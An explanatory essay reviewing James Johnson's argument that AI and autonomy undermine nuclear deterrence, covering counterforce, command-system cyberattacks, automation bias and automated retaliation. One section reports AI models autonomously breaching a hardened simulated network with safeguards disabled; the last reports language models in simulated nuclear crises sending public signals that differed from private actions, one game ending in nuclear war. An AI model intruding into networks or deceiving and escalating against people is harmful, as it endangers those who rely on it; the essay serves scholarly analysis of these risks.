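# James Johnson on whether artificial intelligence forces a paradigm shift in nuclear deterrence

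## Johnson's thesis and the deterrence theory it challenges

Nuclear deterrence is the effort to persuade an adversary not to act, either by threatening nuclear punishment or by denying it the gains it seeks. The strategic studies scholar James Johnson (2020) examined what happens to deterrence when states bring artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems into their armed forces and close to their nuclear weapons. His article, *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, appeared in *Defense & Security Analysis* 36(4), 422–448, when he was an assistant professor at Dublin City University and a non-resident fellow of the Modern War Institute at West Point. In his subtitle he asked whether the theory and practice of deterrence were undergoing a paradigm shift, and he more or less answered yes, arguing that these systems make nuclear war more likely and that deterrence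 theory inherited from the Cold War no longer fits.

Johnson expects AI to reduce stability in a world of several nuclear powers and to make crises escalate more readily to nuclear use. He worries most about inadvertent escalation, in which a state deliberately takes an action that it doesn't expect its rival to see as escalatory. AI could help a state find and attack its rival's nuclear forces, and machines that share in military decisions could misread a signal or act before anyone can correct them. His argument openly assumes that militaries will keep adopting the technology. He is writing about the AI of 2020, mostly image recognition, data analysis, cyber tools and drone swarms. He noted at the time that most researchers thought human-like "general" AI was several decades away, if it came at all.

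Apart from these predictions about the world, Johnson makes a claim about deterrence theory, and its scope varies. In the abstract, he says without qualification that AI and autonomy have left the existing theories "not applicable". In the conclusion, he says this only of classical theories that assume rational human actors. The broad version would rule out the whole field, including the research on misperception and bias that he relies on throughout the article, while the narrow version would rule out only part of it. In the body, he is more cautious still, calling deterrence theory "effectively redundant" only for an imagined confrontation in which machines make most of the decisions on both sides. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute, he again asks whether existing theories apply, but answers only that their assumptions need rethinking.

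In his abstract, Johnson forecasts "fundamentally destabilising outcomes", but his caveats are more cautious and deserve as much weight. He concludes "tentatively" that more automation with less human decision-making will probably raise the risk of inadvertent escalation, other things being equal. He also calls the whole discussion "largely a theoretical and speculative endeavour", because nobody had yet seen AI at work in a real nuclear crisis. Wargames were the nearest thing to evidence.

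### How deterrence works

A state considering an attack weighs what it might gain against what it might lose. The political scientist Alex Wilner, in a chapter for Ouellet, D'Agata and Stewart's *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, describes the two ways to change that calculation. Punishment raises the attacker's expected losses by threatening severe harm afterwards, while denial lowers its expected gains by making the attack likely to fail. In both cases the adversary can still act but chooses not to. Wilner distinguishes this from defeat, in which the adversary is stopped by destroying its army.

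Cold War deterrence relied mainly on the threat of punishment. Each superpower kept enough hidden, mobile or hardened weapons to retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. When both sides have it, the result is mutually assured destruction.

Johnson borrows from Wilner three conditions that decide whether deterrence is effective and credible:

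- Both sides must be rational enough for threats to shape what they do.
- The adversary must believe that the defender has the capability and the resolve to carry out its threat.
- The defender must communicate the threat so that the adversary understands it, and must also reassure the adversary that compliance will bring safety.

People tend to forget that deterrence also requires reassurance. A threat of punishment loses its force if the target expects to be punished anyway. Johnson cites President Kennedy's public pledge in 1962 not to invade Cuba, which helped end the missile crisis by assuring the Soviet Union that backing down would not invite further demands. Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, traces the same requirement to Thomas Schelling, the American economist whose books of the 1960s shaped the field. In the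 later chapter, Wilner gives a longer list, adding that both sides must have some preference for avoiding violence and that deterrence works best when the defender knows who the adversary is, which is often a problem in cyberspace.

The rationality condition is weaker than it may seem. An actor can be rational given its own beliefs and still look irrational to an opponent with different ones, and Johnson notes that policymakers confuse "rational" with "reasonable". Rational actors can also fail to deter each other. Each side knows its own resolve better than the other does and has reason to exaggerate it, so a sincere threat and a bluff may look alike. A weaker state may believe a threat and still fight a war it expects to lose, because it fears that giving way will bring new demands. Johnson draws these points from earlier scholars, and they complicate his case. If AI made deterrence fail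 more often, that alone would not show that rational deterrence theory had stopped working, because the theory already allows for such failures.

### Stability and escalation

Strategic stability exists when no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first, escalate in a crisis or enter an arms race. Johnson accordingly divides it into first-strike stability, crisis stability and arms-race stability. First-strike stability holds when every state fears that launching a surprise attack would bring devastating retaliation from the weapons that survive. It depends directly on second-strike capability, so anything that makes retaliatory weapons easier to find puts it at risk.

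Crisis stability means that a crisis does not create its own pressure to escalate. The danger is what Schelling called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". One government wonders whether its rival is about to strike and considers striking first. The rival can guess this, so it also has a reason to strike first, and the first government can guess that too. This can happen even if neither wants a war. Johnson stresses the role of psychology, arguing that leaders under time pressure judge badly, overestimate the chance that the other side is about to attack, and fail to see that their own precautions look like preparations for an attack.

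Arms-race stability applies in peacetime and can emerge when neither side's forces have a gap in numbers or quality that the other could exploit.

Even on Johnson's account, AI can strengthen deterrence as well as weaken it. If only one of two rivals has AI-enabled autonomous weapons, its threats may become more credible. If both have them, each may see them as a cheap, low-risk way to probe the other with small provocations, which can escalate. Outsiders also find it hard to judge how good an AI system is. An adversary will be too cautious if it overestimates the system and not cautious enough if it underestimates it. The net effect then depends on which side has which systems and what each believes about them, a much less definite conclusion than the one in the abstract.

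Johnson has a further argument for the first of his two predictions, which concerns several nuclear powers. Cold War deterrence involved two main players who came to know each other fairly well. With more players, each will respond to the new technology in its own way, and misreadings can spread from one pair of rivals to a third state. Some governments may cut corners on safety and testing to get ahead or to make up for weaker conventional forces. In closed political systems, intelligence officers may be afraid to contradict the leader, whose view of the adversary then becomes less accurate. Johnson thinks better intelligence from AI is unlikely to reduce these tensions, since every side would need equal access to the information, confidence in its accuracy and benign intentions. He admits, though, that the explicit links between the structure of the international system and developments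 in AI "are not clear". Much of this pessimism would also apply to a world of several nuclear powers without AI.

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one side considers significant. Thresholds are partly in the eye of the beholder, and that is why the intention behind an act matters so much. Johnson distinguishes three routes:

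- **Deliberate escalation.** A state crosses a threshold knowingly, in the hope of gaining by it. Germany did so in the First World War when it turned to unrestricted submarine warfare against shipping bound for Britain.
- **Inadvertent escalation.** A state acts on purpose but does not foresee how the other side will take it. In 1950 United Nations forces pushed north into North Korea, and China, to the surprise of commanders who had discounted the possibility, entered the war.
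- **Accidental escalation.** Something happens that no leader intended, such as a technical fault, a mistake or an unauthorised act. In August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake, and Britain bombed Berlin the next night.

Johnson imagines a non-state group that attacks a country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that detect attacks, decide on nuclear use and carry orders. The group makes the attack look like the work of a rival state, and the victim deliberately retaliates because it wrongly believes the rival was responsible.

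A threat can stop only an act that somebody is considering. A stronger threat will not stop a government that does not realise it is about to cross a line; somebody has to tell it where the line is. Johnson forecasts more inadvertent escalation in particular, which deterrence was never well suited to prevent.

The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a fair warning against assuming that any collision at sea will start a war, but it counts more against accidental war than against inadvertent escalation as Johnson uses the term. In Korea, leaders in Washington and Beijing authorised their moves, yet the American side did not expect the escalation that followed. The same analysis accepts that provocative incidents can escalate a crisis.

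### The waves of deterrence research

Johnson places his argument in a history of deterrence theory that scholars usually divide into waves. Lonergan credits this division to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who identified three waves in 1979. The first came just after the Second World War, when a few scholars tried to work out what the atomic bomb meant for strategy. In the second, during the 1950s and 1960s, theorists used simple game theory to build most of the concepts described above. In the third, during the 1970s, scholars tested those concepts against historical cases and questioned whether leaders decide as rationally as they do in the models. Later writers added a fourth wave, on terrorists and so-called rogue states. Johnson dates it from the end of the Cold War. Wilner, in Ouellet and colleagues, describes the 1990s as a fallow period and dates the revival to the attacks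 of 11 September 2001.

Johnson uses "fifth wave" for the work that brings non-human agents into deterrence theory, and he calls it a conceptual break with what came before. Others use the label differently. One work Johnson cites for it, by Tim Prior (2018) in *Resilience*, describes societies and institutions that can absorb an attack, adapt and recover, so that an attacker has less to gain. This idea has little connection to AI. It is a form of denial, and Prior presents it as a complement to older methods, including punishment. Sweijs and Osinga, at the end of the 26-chapter *Deterrence in the 21st Century* (a different book from the one with Wilner's chapter), asked whether a fifth wave was emerging at all and looked at military, technological and social changes together. Lonergan applies the term to new technologies and domains such as cyberspace and AI, which is closer to Johnson's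 use but does not imply a break with earlier theory. Wilner considers the existence of a fifth wave "still up for debate".

Michael Rühle also objected to the enterprise itself, complaining in *In Defense of Deterrence* (2020) that self-described fifth-wave research stretches the concept of deterrence "beyond recognition". He was criticising attempts to deter hybrid and other non-military threats, so his complaint does not directly apply to Johnson's argument about nuclear weapons, but it does show how loose the fifth-wave label had become by the year Johnson adopted it. In his abstract, Johnson appeals to a "growing consensus" in favour of new concepts. Scholars may well agree that deterrence theory needs them, but they had not agreed on which ones, and few of those named here were asking for a theory of non-human agents.

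Johnson uses "classical theory" to mean the early waves of deterrence theory, which were built around known adversaries and mutually assured destruction. Scholars in the field had been attacking the early waves' assumption of rational human decision-makers since the 1970s, about forty years before he wrote. Johnson adds a new reason to doubt that assumption, which is that some of the decision-makers may not be human.

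## How AI could make nuclear forces easier to attack

Part of Johnson's case concerns counterforce, meaning attacks on an adversary's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. This part would hold even if people kept making every nuclear decision themselves. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes three ways AI could weaken second-strike capability: finding mobile missiles and submarines, assisting cyberattacks on nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3), and coordinating drone swarms. To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly all of its nuclear weapons, because even a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities.

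### Finding missiles and submarines

A mobile missile is safe as long as the attacker doesn't know where its launcher is. Satellites, aircraft and radio intercepts provide glimpses of launchers, but far more data than analysts can sort through in time. Johnson expects machine learning to pick launchers out of the imagery, combine the glimpses into a single track and help guide a weapon on its final approach. Autonomous sensors could wait near the launchers. He thinks conventional weapons might then be enough for the attack. The *Introduction* to a 2026 *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies raises the worry that an attacker may calculate that its victim would hesitate to answer a non-nuclear strike with nuclear weapons. Retaliation would then look less certain even if many weapons survived.

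All of this has to work for nearly every launcher at once. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that the attacker must track the launchers simultaneously across what may be a very large country, pass their positions to its weapons and wait for the weapons to arrive. By then the launchers will have moved, so knowing where they were at one moment is not enough to hit them. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the US National Security Council, described the same delay in a 2026 interview, ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He said that if the intelligence on a launcher in a forest is slightly out of date, the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying it. A conventional weapon already loitering nearby could do so faster.

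Johnson is more doubtful in his notes than in his main text. In the notes he cites a 2018 RAND paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, which estimated that AI would solve some of these problems soon, but that many of the difficulties in tracking and targeting mobile missiles would probably remain for more than two decades. That timeline deserves little weight now because it predates today's AI. Horowitz's obstacles are a better guide, since several of them, such as the time a weapon needs to reach its target, have little to do with how good the software is.

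Johnson discusses Sea Hunter, an uncrewed surface vessel from a US military research programme for tracking quiet diesel-electric submarines. Some observers think such vessels could make the oceans "transparent", exposing submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Johnson calls the feasibility of this "highly contested". An uncrewed vessel would have to detect a submarine, follow it and report its position, all without being noticed. Horowitz doubts that underwater drones can do this, because they are small, carry limited power and have trouble communicating through water. Sensors in chokepoints, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, look more promising. But he thinks that even for British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, the number of sensors needed would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI.

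Former officials disagree about how long submarines can stay hidden. Vaddi does not expect submarines to become easy to find soon, although he says that even a 10% increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. Chris McGuire, who worked on US–Russian arms control at the State Department, told ChinaTalk that he was "profoundly worried". He argued that AI needs less and less signal to distinguish a vessel from background noise, and that the United States cannot count on hiding something hundreds of feet long for the next five to ten years. He would still build the new Columbia-class submarines. McGuire was extrapolating from a trend and named no system that can reliably find submarines today. The public evidence in 2026 therefore suggests that submarines and mobile launchers remain hard to find and destroy, though navies have good reason to keep their best detection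 methods secret.

### Concealment and deception

Geist, one of the two researchers behind the RAND estimate, later wrote *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), which challenges the idea of a battlefield on which nothing can hide. Geist argues that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if retaliatory forces remain hard to attack. Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), quotes Johnson among the analysts who expect AI to expose those forces, then gives Geist's two reasons for doubting this.

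Sensor data may be wrong, sometimes because the enemy planted it. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of which ones are unreliable, and can't get it from more data of the same uncertain quality. A second difficulty comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem takes. Many different situations on the ground could produce the same sensor readings. Extra sensors rule some of them out, but they also add readings to fit together. In the worst case, that work grows faster than anyone can add computing power, and the answer is useless if it arrives after the launchers have moved.

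Lin notes that the result behind this second argument applies to the worst case, and a commander may only ever face easier ones. An approximate answer may also take far less computing and still be good enough. This objection is fair for most military purposes, but a disarming strike leaves much less room for approximation because the launchers it misses can fire back.

Geist's more practical argument is that states will respond to attempts to find their nuclear forces. A state knows its own launchers and submarines better than its rival does, and it can test decoys and other countermeasures against its own simulated attacks. Lin notes that operators of ballistic missiles added multiple warheads and decoys when anti-missile defences threatened them, and that air forces turned to jamming and low flight when radar exposed their aircraft. AI can help design such countermeasures. Karadeniz (2025),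 in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. Lonergan cites the same idea as a reason why AI might leave nuclear deterrence intact. Countermeasures may not always keep the hiding state ahead, and a poor state may not be able to afford to keep developing them, but any assessment of Johnson's first route has to consider them as well as improvements in sensors.

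### Cyberattacks on command and warning systems

Weapons that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their launch. Johnson fears that hackers could block orders, blind early-warning systems or make them report an attack that isn't happening. An intruder would have to enter a protected network, remain unnoticed and understand unfamiliar equipment well enough to change what it does. AI could reduce the skill and labour this takes by automating these long intrusions, known as advanced persistent threats. Johnson suggests that submarines, isolated from outside networks when submerged, may be more exposed while docked for maintenance. An attacker could also corrupt the data used to train a warning system, so that it fails to recognise certain patterns. The danger is greatest for a state that practises launch on warning, firing after sensors report an attack but before it lands, because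 its leaders would have only minutes to check the report.

Johnson's prediction that AI would make skilled intrusion cheaper has held up well. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. In April, the first model to complete the institute's earlier, weakly defended network had succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

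These results do not show that anyone can breach NC3. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Without defenders, the test could not measure whether the intruder would have stayed hidden, which Johnson's scenario requires. Unlike a company network, a nuclear command system uses specialised and secret equipment, so an attacker can't easily rehearse. Even after getting in, an intruder trying to disarm a state would have to cut every route by which an order might reach the weapons, and McGuire says the American system has backups even for a strike that kills the leadership.

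Results on real products are impressive but more mixed. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". The British institute considers its own results consistent with the "Critical" cyber rating of both Astra models, which OpenAI defines as including the ability to plan and carry out novel attacks on "hardened targets" from only a high-level goal. Nuclear command systems are surely hardened targets, but the institute did not test one. Its results give the people who run NC3 good reason to recheck their defences, but they don't measure how good those defences are.

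Even a failed or harmless intrusion could be dangerous. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts would regard a break-in to China's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network as highly escalatory, even if the intruder only wanted information about cyber threats. Russian analysts tend to consider their network fairly isolated. Some command systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a state might mistake an attack on the conventional side for the start of an attempt to disarm it.

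### Drone swarms

Johnson imagines four uses for swarms of cooperating drones. They could search for mobile launchers and their command posts, help deliver nuclear or conventional weapons through missile defences, and jam or destroy radars and communications ahead of a larger attack. At sea, they could overwhelm a submarine's defences and hunt it down. The drones would need enough range and power to reach their targets and would have to keep communicating while the defender tried to shoot them down or jam them. Johnson acknowledges that power remains a problem and that drones may not be the best tool for these missions. He also notes that swarms could strengthen missile defences.

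His evidence for the delivery role is thin. He cites Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and the American B-21 bomber, which he describes as "optionally manned", but neither is a swarm. Horowitz reports that observers dispute whether Poseidon exists and that the United States decided against an uncrewed nuclear B-21. Swarms used as scouts face the same obstacles as other sensors. A drone that finds a launcher must still report it in time, and an underwater drone needs enough power. The roundtable's *Introduction* suggests that AI-enabled surveillance, swarms and very fast munitions together could put even the most survivable forces at "some additional risk". That risk is worth worrying about, but it is well short of a reliable disarming strike.

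### Why belief can be enough

Much of Johnson's argument holds despite these doubts because it depends on what a government believes about its own forces. Suppose one state improves its surveillance for use in a conventional war. Its rival can't see how well the new system works or what it is for, and concludes that its own missiles are now exposed. In a crisis, the rival fears losing them if it waits, so it raises their alert level or considers using them early, which sets off the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. This can happen even if the first state has no working method of destroying the missiles and no intention of trying.

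Johnson thinks this is especially likely between the United States and its main rivals, because Chinese and Russian strategists tend to assume the worst about new American capabilities. American reassurances have limited effect because the fear has some basis in policy. Vaddi acknowledges that US nuclear strategy includes threatening an adversary's nuclear forces.

Still, feeling exposed does not make a first strike attractive. A frightened state that attacks a rival whose nuclear weapons can survive the strike risks being destroyed in retaliation. It can instead disperse its launchers or build better decoys. Vaddi also stresses how strongly leaders in very different political systems have wanted to avoid using nuclear weapons. A state's belief that its forces are vulnerable probably does more to shorten decision times and provoke arms competition than to cause deliberate first use. Horowitz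 proposes that the more confidence states have in their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to use AI in nuclear systems in dangerous ways, but he acknowledges that there is almost no empirical evidence yet to test this.

### Insecure governments and several nuclear powers

A state's precautions can alarm other countries besides its rival. If China expanded its arsenal in response to American surveillance, India might feel less secure and expand its own, which would worry Pakistan. Johnson cites research on this chain of four countries.

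Johnson also expects the type of government to matter. A leader who fears losing power may assume the worst about a rival. Johnson expects intelligence to be distorted in closed political systems, which may instead make a leader overconfident, particularly where no general staff connects the intelligence services with the armed forces and the political leadership. He adds that AI-enhanced tools that supply news almost in real time could complicate matters further. These tendencies can lead to different errors, so knowing that a regime is closed doesn't tell us whether it will overreact or fail to react. Open societies misread their rivals too, and one of Johnson's own sources is a study of chronic misperception between the United States and Iraq.

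A government that considers its retaliatory forces insecure has, in his account, five responses, which it can combine:

- Change its doctrine, for example by adopting launch on warning or abandoning a promise not to use nuclear weapons first.
- Raise the alert level of its weapons.
- Modernise or expand its arsenal.
- Develop AI to strengthen deterrence.
- Automate retaliation, in the extreme case by letting machines decide to launch.

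Johnson names North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps China as states that might be drawn to automation. Launch on warning and higher alert levels are more dangerous responses than a larger or better hidden arsenal, because they leave leaders less time to think. The latter may feed an arms race, but it can also restore confidence. It will be hard to tell when AI is the cause of such changes. According to Johnson's notes, China, India and Pakistan have reportedly moved away from storing warheads separately from their missiles, but this was in connection with their growing submarine forces.

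### Johnson's remedies

Most of Johnson's remedies address the later steps in this chain. Taking weapons off high alert would give people time to discover that an alarm was false before they launched. Separating warheads from missiles would go further, because even if a warning system was hacked or mistaken, nobody could fire a nuclear-armed missile until crews had attached the warhead. A policy of no first use, if rivals believed it, would reduce their fear of a surprise attack and so their reason to strike early. He also recommends smaller arsenals, forces designed only for deterrence and stronger cyber defences for NC3.

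The states that most need some of these measures may find them hardest to adopt. A state that thinks its rival can find its missiles will be reluctant to store the warheads elsewhere, because retaliating would take longer and the warheads might be easier to attack. Reducing its arsenal would also leave the attacker fewer weapons to find. Such steps make most sense for a state that already trusts its forces to survive, so better concealment may have to come first.

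Arms control could limit the capabilities that cause the fear in the first place. Johnson wants it to include more countries than the old agreements between the two superpowers, and he cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a success. But he concedes that AI will be harder to control than nuclear technology because it is widely available and has many civilian uses. Vaddi can imagine countries making a narrower agreement in calmer times to leave one another's ballistic missile submarines alone, but he doubts that the United States would give up the ability to hunt them, since it would want that ability if a nuclear war began.

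## What changes when machines take part in nuclear decisions

A state whose missiles would survive an attack still has to work out whether an attack is under way and what its enemy intends. In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Johnson asks whether using machines for this work would be a "double-edged sword" for deterrence. He thinks decision aids might correct some of the errors of leaders at war, who stick with failing plans because of what they have already put into them, misjudge risks and go along with the group around them. These aids could also give commanders better information sooner and take over repetitive tasks in which tired people make mistakes.

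Johnson expects people to keep making nuclear decisions for the foreseeable future, with AI mostly doing supporting jobs such as analysing data and managing stockpiles. This doesn't reassure him much, because software that ranks threats or picks targets out of satellite images affects what a commander believes is happening, and the commander may not notice how much. A tool bought for the battlefield could therefore influence a decision about nuclear weapons.

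Militaries already rely on AI decision aids in conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System in the war against Iran to bring commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. In a companion article on delegating strategic decisions to machines, Johnson argues that decision aids will be "fundamentally destabilizing" because they replace human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition. Whether they replace these abilities depends largely on how people use them.

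### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to trust a machine's output more than they should. An officer might overlook an attack because no alarm has sounded, or act on a false alarm. The second error is more frightening in a nuclear crisis. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American strike. Stanislav Petrov, the key officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, warn that the next person in his position may trust the machine.

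Recent evidence on future officers is mildly encouraging. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a target. Each cadet then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets' results with those of 702 members of the public in nine countries, similar in age and education, who had done the same task. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at judging how far to trust the algorithm. The researchers think military training and teaching about AI may explain this, but they cannot prove it.

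Cadets did better than civilians in the comparison, but that is far from showing that officers in a nuclear command post would be safe from automation bias. Fewer than half of the cadets contacted completed the survey. Those who did spent a median of 12 minutes on it, and their wrong answers had no deadly consequences. Still, the result is evidence against treating automation bias as a fixed human weakness that will spoil any decision aid.

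More accurate machines may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A good nuclear warning system would be consistently accurate, and its operators might never see it make a mistake in their whole careers. Horowitz expects automation bias to decline as people gain experience with AI. This seems likely for tools that soldiers use every day, but officers get no experience with real nuclear attacks, so exercises would have to include convincing false alarms.

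Teaching officers to distrust machines would create a different danger. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Automated retaliation

Part of the appeal of automation is that it might solve an old problem with nuclear threats. Once an attack has destroyed a country, its surviving leaders gain little by destroying the attacker, so the attacker might bet that they won't retaliate. Strategists compare such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can prevent a crash. A state that hands retaliation to a machine would give up its ability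 to back down in much the same way. Johnson accepts that, at first sight, this could resolve the problem and make deterrence more stable.

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind during the Cold War, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand". According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it worked in stages:

1. Once active, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
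2. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the Soviet leadership.
3. If there was no link, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

A person therefore still had to order the launch. Johnson's notes describe Perimeter as able to retaliate "whether humans wanted to or not", which doesn't fit this account. His notes on whether the system is still in use are also hard to reconcile. In one, he cites a Russian commander who confirmed in 2011 that it was on combat duty, and in another he mentions reports that President Putin had considered reactivating it. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form. Perimeter is a good precedent for automating attack detection and the transfer of authority, but a weak one for letting a machine launch.

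To deter an attack, a fully automated system must be sufficiently more likely to launch after an attack than by mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker would gain 10 from attacking and lose 200 from either retaliation or a mistaken launch. Let p be the chance of retaliation after an attack, and q the chance of a mistaken launch when there has been no attack. The attacker's expected payoff is 10 − 200p if it attacks and −200q if it holds back. Holding back is better only if −200q > 10 − 200p, which simplifies to p − q > 5%.

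| Defender's system | p | q | Attacking | Holding back | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who may not retaliate | 3% | 0% | +4 | 0 | Fails |
| Automation with few false launches | 15% | 1% | −20 | −2 | Holds |
| Automation with many false launches | 15% | 11% | −20 | −22 | Fails |

Retaliation is just as likely in the last case as in the second, but the adversary is no longer safe if it holds back, so the last case lacks the reassurance that deterrence requires. Even in the second case, the defender achieves deterrence by accepting a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

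The calculation depends on the attacker's own estimates of p and q, and nobody has a good way of estimating q. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that machines have very little real-world data on nuclear war to learn from. They add that machine-learning systems are harder to understand than systems with fixed rules, such as Perimeter, and may make errors that those systems would be less likely to make.

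### Do automated threats work?

Schwartz and Horowitz also tested how people respond to an automated threat. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, humans keep control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect such an attack.

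The first study, in September 2023, had 800 British participants. Automation added 12.3 percentage points to their average estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line. It also made them more reluctant to cross it, with 20% strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. Between 42% and 47% still supported crossing the line.

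Automation also added more than 13 points to the perceived chance of a mistaken launch even if NATO did not cross the line. In the calculation above, p and q rose by about the same amount, which should not have made backing down more attractive, but participants became more willing to do it. They may have been reacting to a general sense of danger rather than comparing the two risks. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could itself make the target of a threat back down.

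The other two studies gave weaker and less consistent results. In the second, conducted in February 2024 with about 1,060 members of the public, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence stating that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible. They seemed more willing to back down, but this difference was no longer statistically significant.

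In the third study, in October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament each read both versions. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases and did not consider accidents significantly more likely with automation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system, or may have thought voters would more easily forgive a retreat from a machine. Either could be right, but the theory predicted a different mechanism, that automation would make the threat more believable.

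All the participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order. Those given the automated version also read that the agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would seldom have such certainty. Johnson stresses that an automated posture would be difficult to demonstrate before a crisis, and he thinks the implicit threat could make the crisis worse. An automated threat can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt could weaken the effect, and suggest that a state could make its claim more credible by testing the system or by making public and private statements. Their experiments show what an automated threat might achieve once the other side believes it, but not how a state would convince the other side.

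They also complicate Johnson's account of who would benefit from automation. He discusses it mainly as a way for a vulnerable state to deter a stronger one, but in this scenario Putin uses it to protect a conquest, which shows that making threats more credible can also help an aggressor.

### Reading an adversary's signals

Johnson is at least as worried about the days before an attack, when each side is trying to judge the other's intentions, as he is about automated retaliation after one. A government may move its forces to show resolve while still hoping to avoid a war. Johnson fears that a system programmed to seek tactical advantage would mistake such a move for the start of an attack, or ignore an attempt to calm things down.

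Johnson's main evidence is a wargame run by the American research institute RAND and described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong explains that the game is set in a future where China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all sides have AI and autonomous systems. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring much. Instead, the game escalated until people died, which "really raised the temperature". Wong reports that the machines escalated in ways the human players did not expect and couldn't manage.

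Johnson reports that the game's tentative findings "demonstrated" a generally lower risk of escalation when people made most of the decisions, because they had more time to find a way out and understood signals better. He adds, more speculatively, that the risk was higher when machines made most of them. Johnson gives the game more weight than RAND does in its own summary. There, RAND lists as an insight from the game that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. It treats as wider implications for deterrence the ideas that different mixes of people and machines "could affect" escalation and that machines will probably be worse at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A single exploratory game could hardly demonstrate these two ideas, though they are reasonable inferences by experienced analysts.

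The game also concerned conventional conflict. Players may take risks with drones or ships that they would not take with nuclear weapons, and RAND recommended further games at the strategic level. The game is still relevant to automated retaliation in one respect, because players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, much as Johnson expects governments to do.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

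Johnson suggests that machines may misread signals because they lack theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and intend. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) provides the most direct test so far. Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time.

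The models wrote at length about their opponents' beliefs, credibility and intentions, and many of their forecasts were good. Claude's were off by an average of 85 points on a ladder of actions that went up to 1,000. But the models could fail to turn their analysis of an opponent into a correct prediction, even when the stakes were highest. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal preparations for a real strike, then forecast only another threat. The game ended that turn in full-scale nuclear war. Payne can't be certain that the written reasoning caused the choices, but a flat claim that machines cannot reason about other minds now looks out of date.

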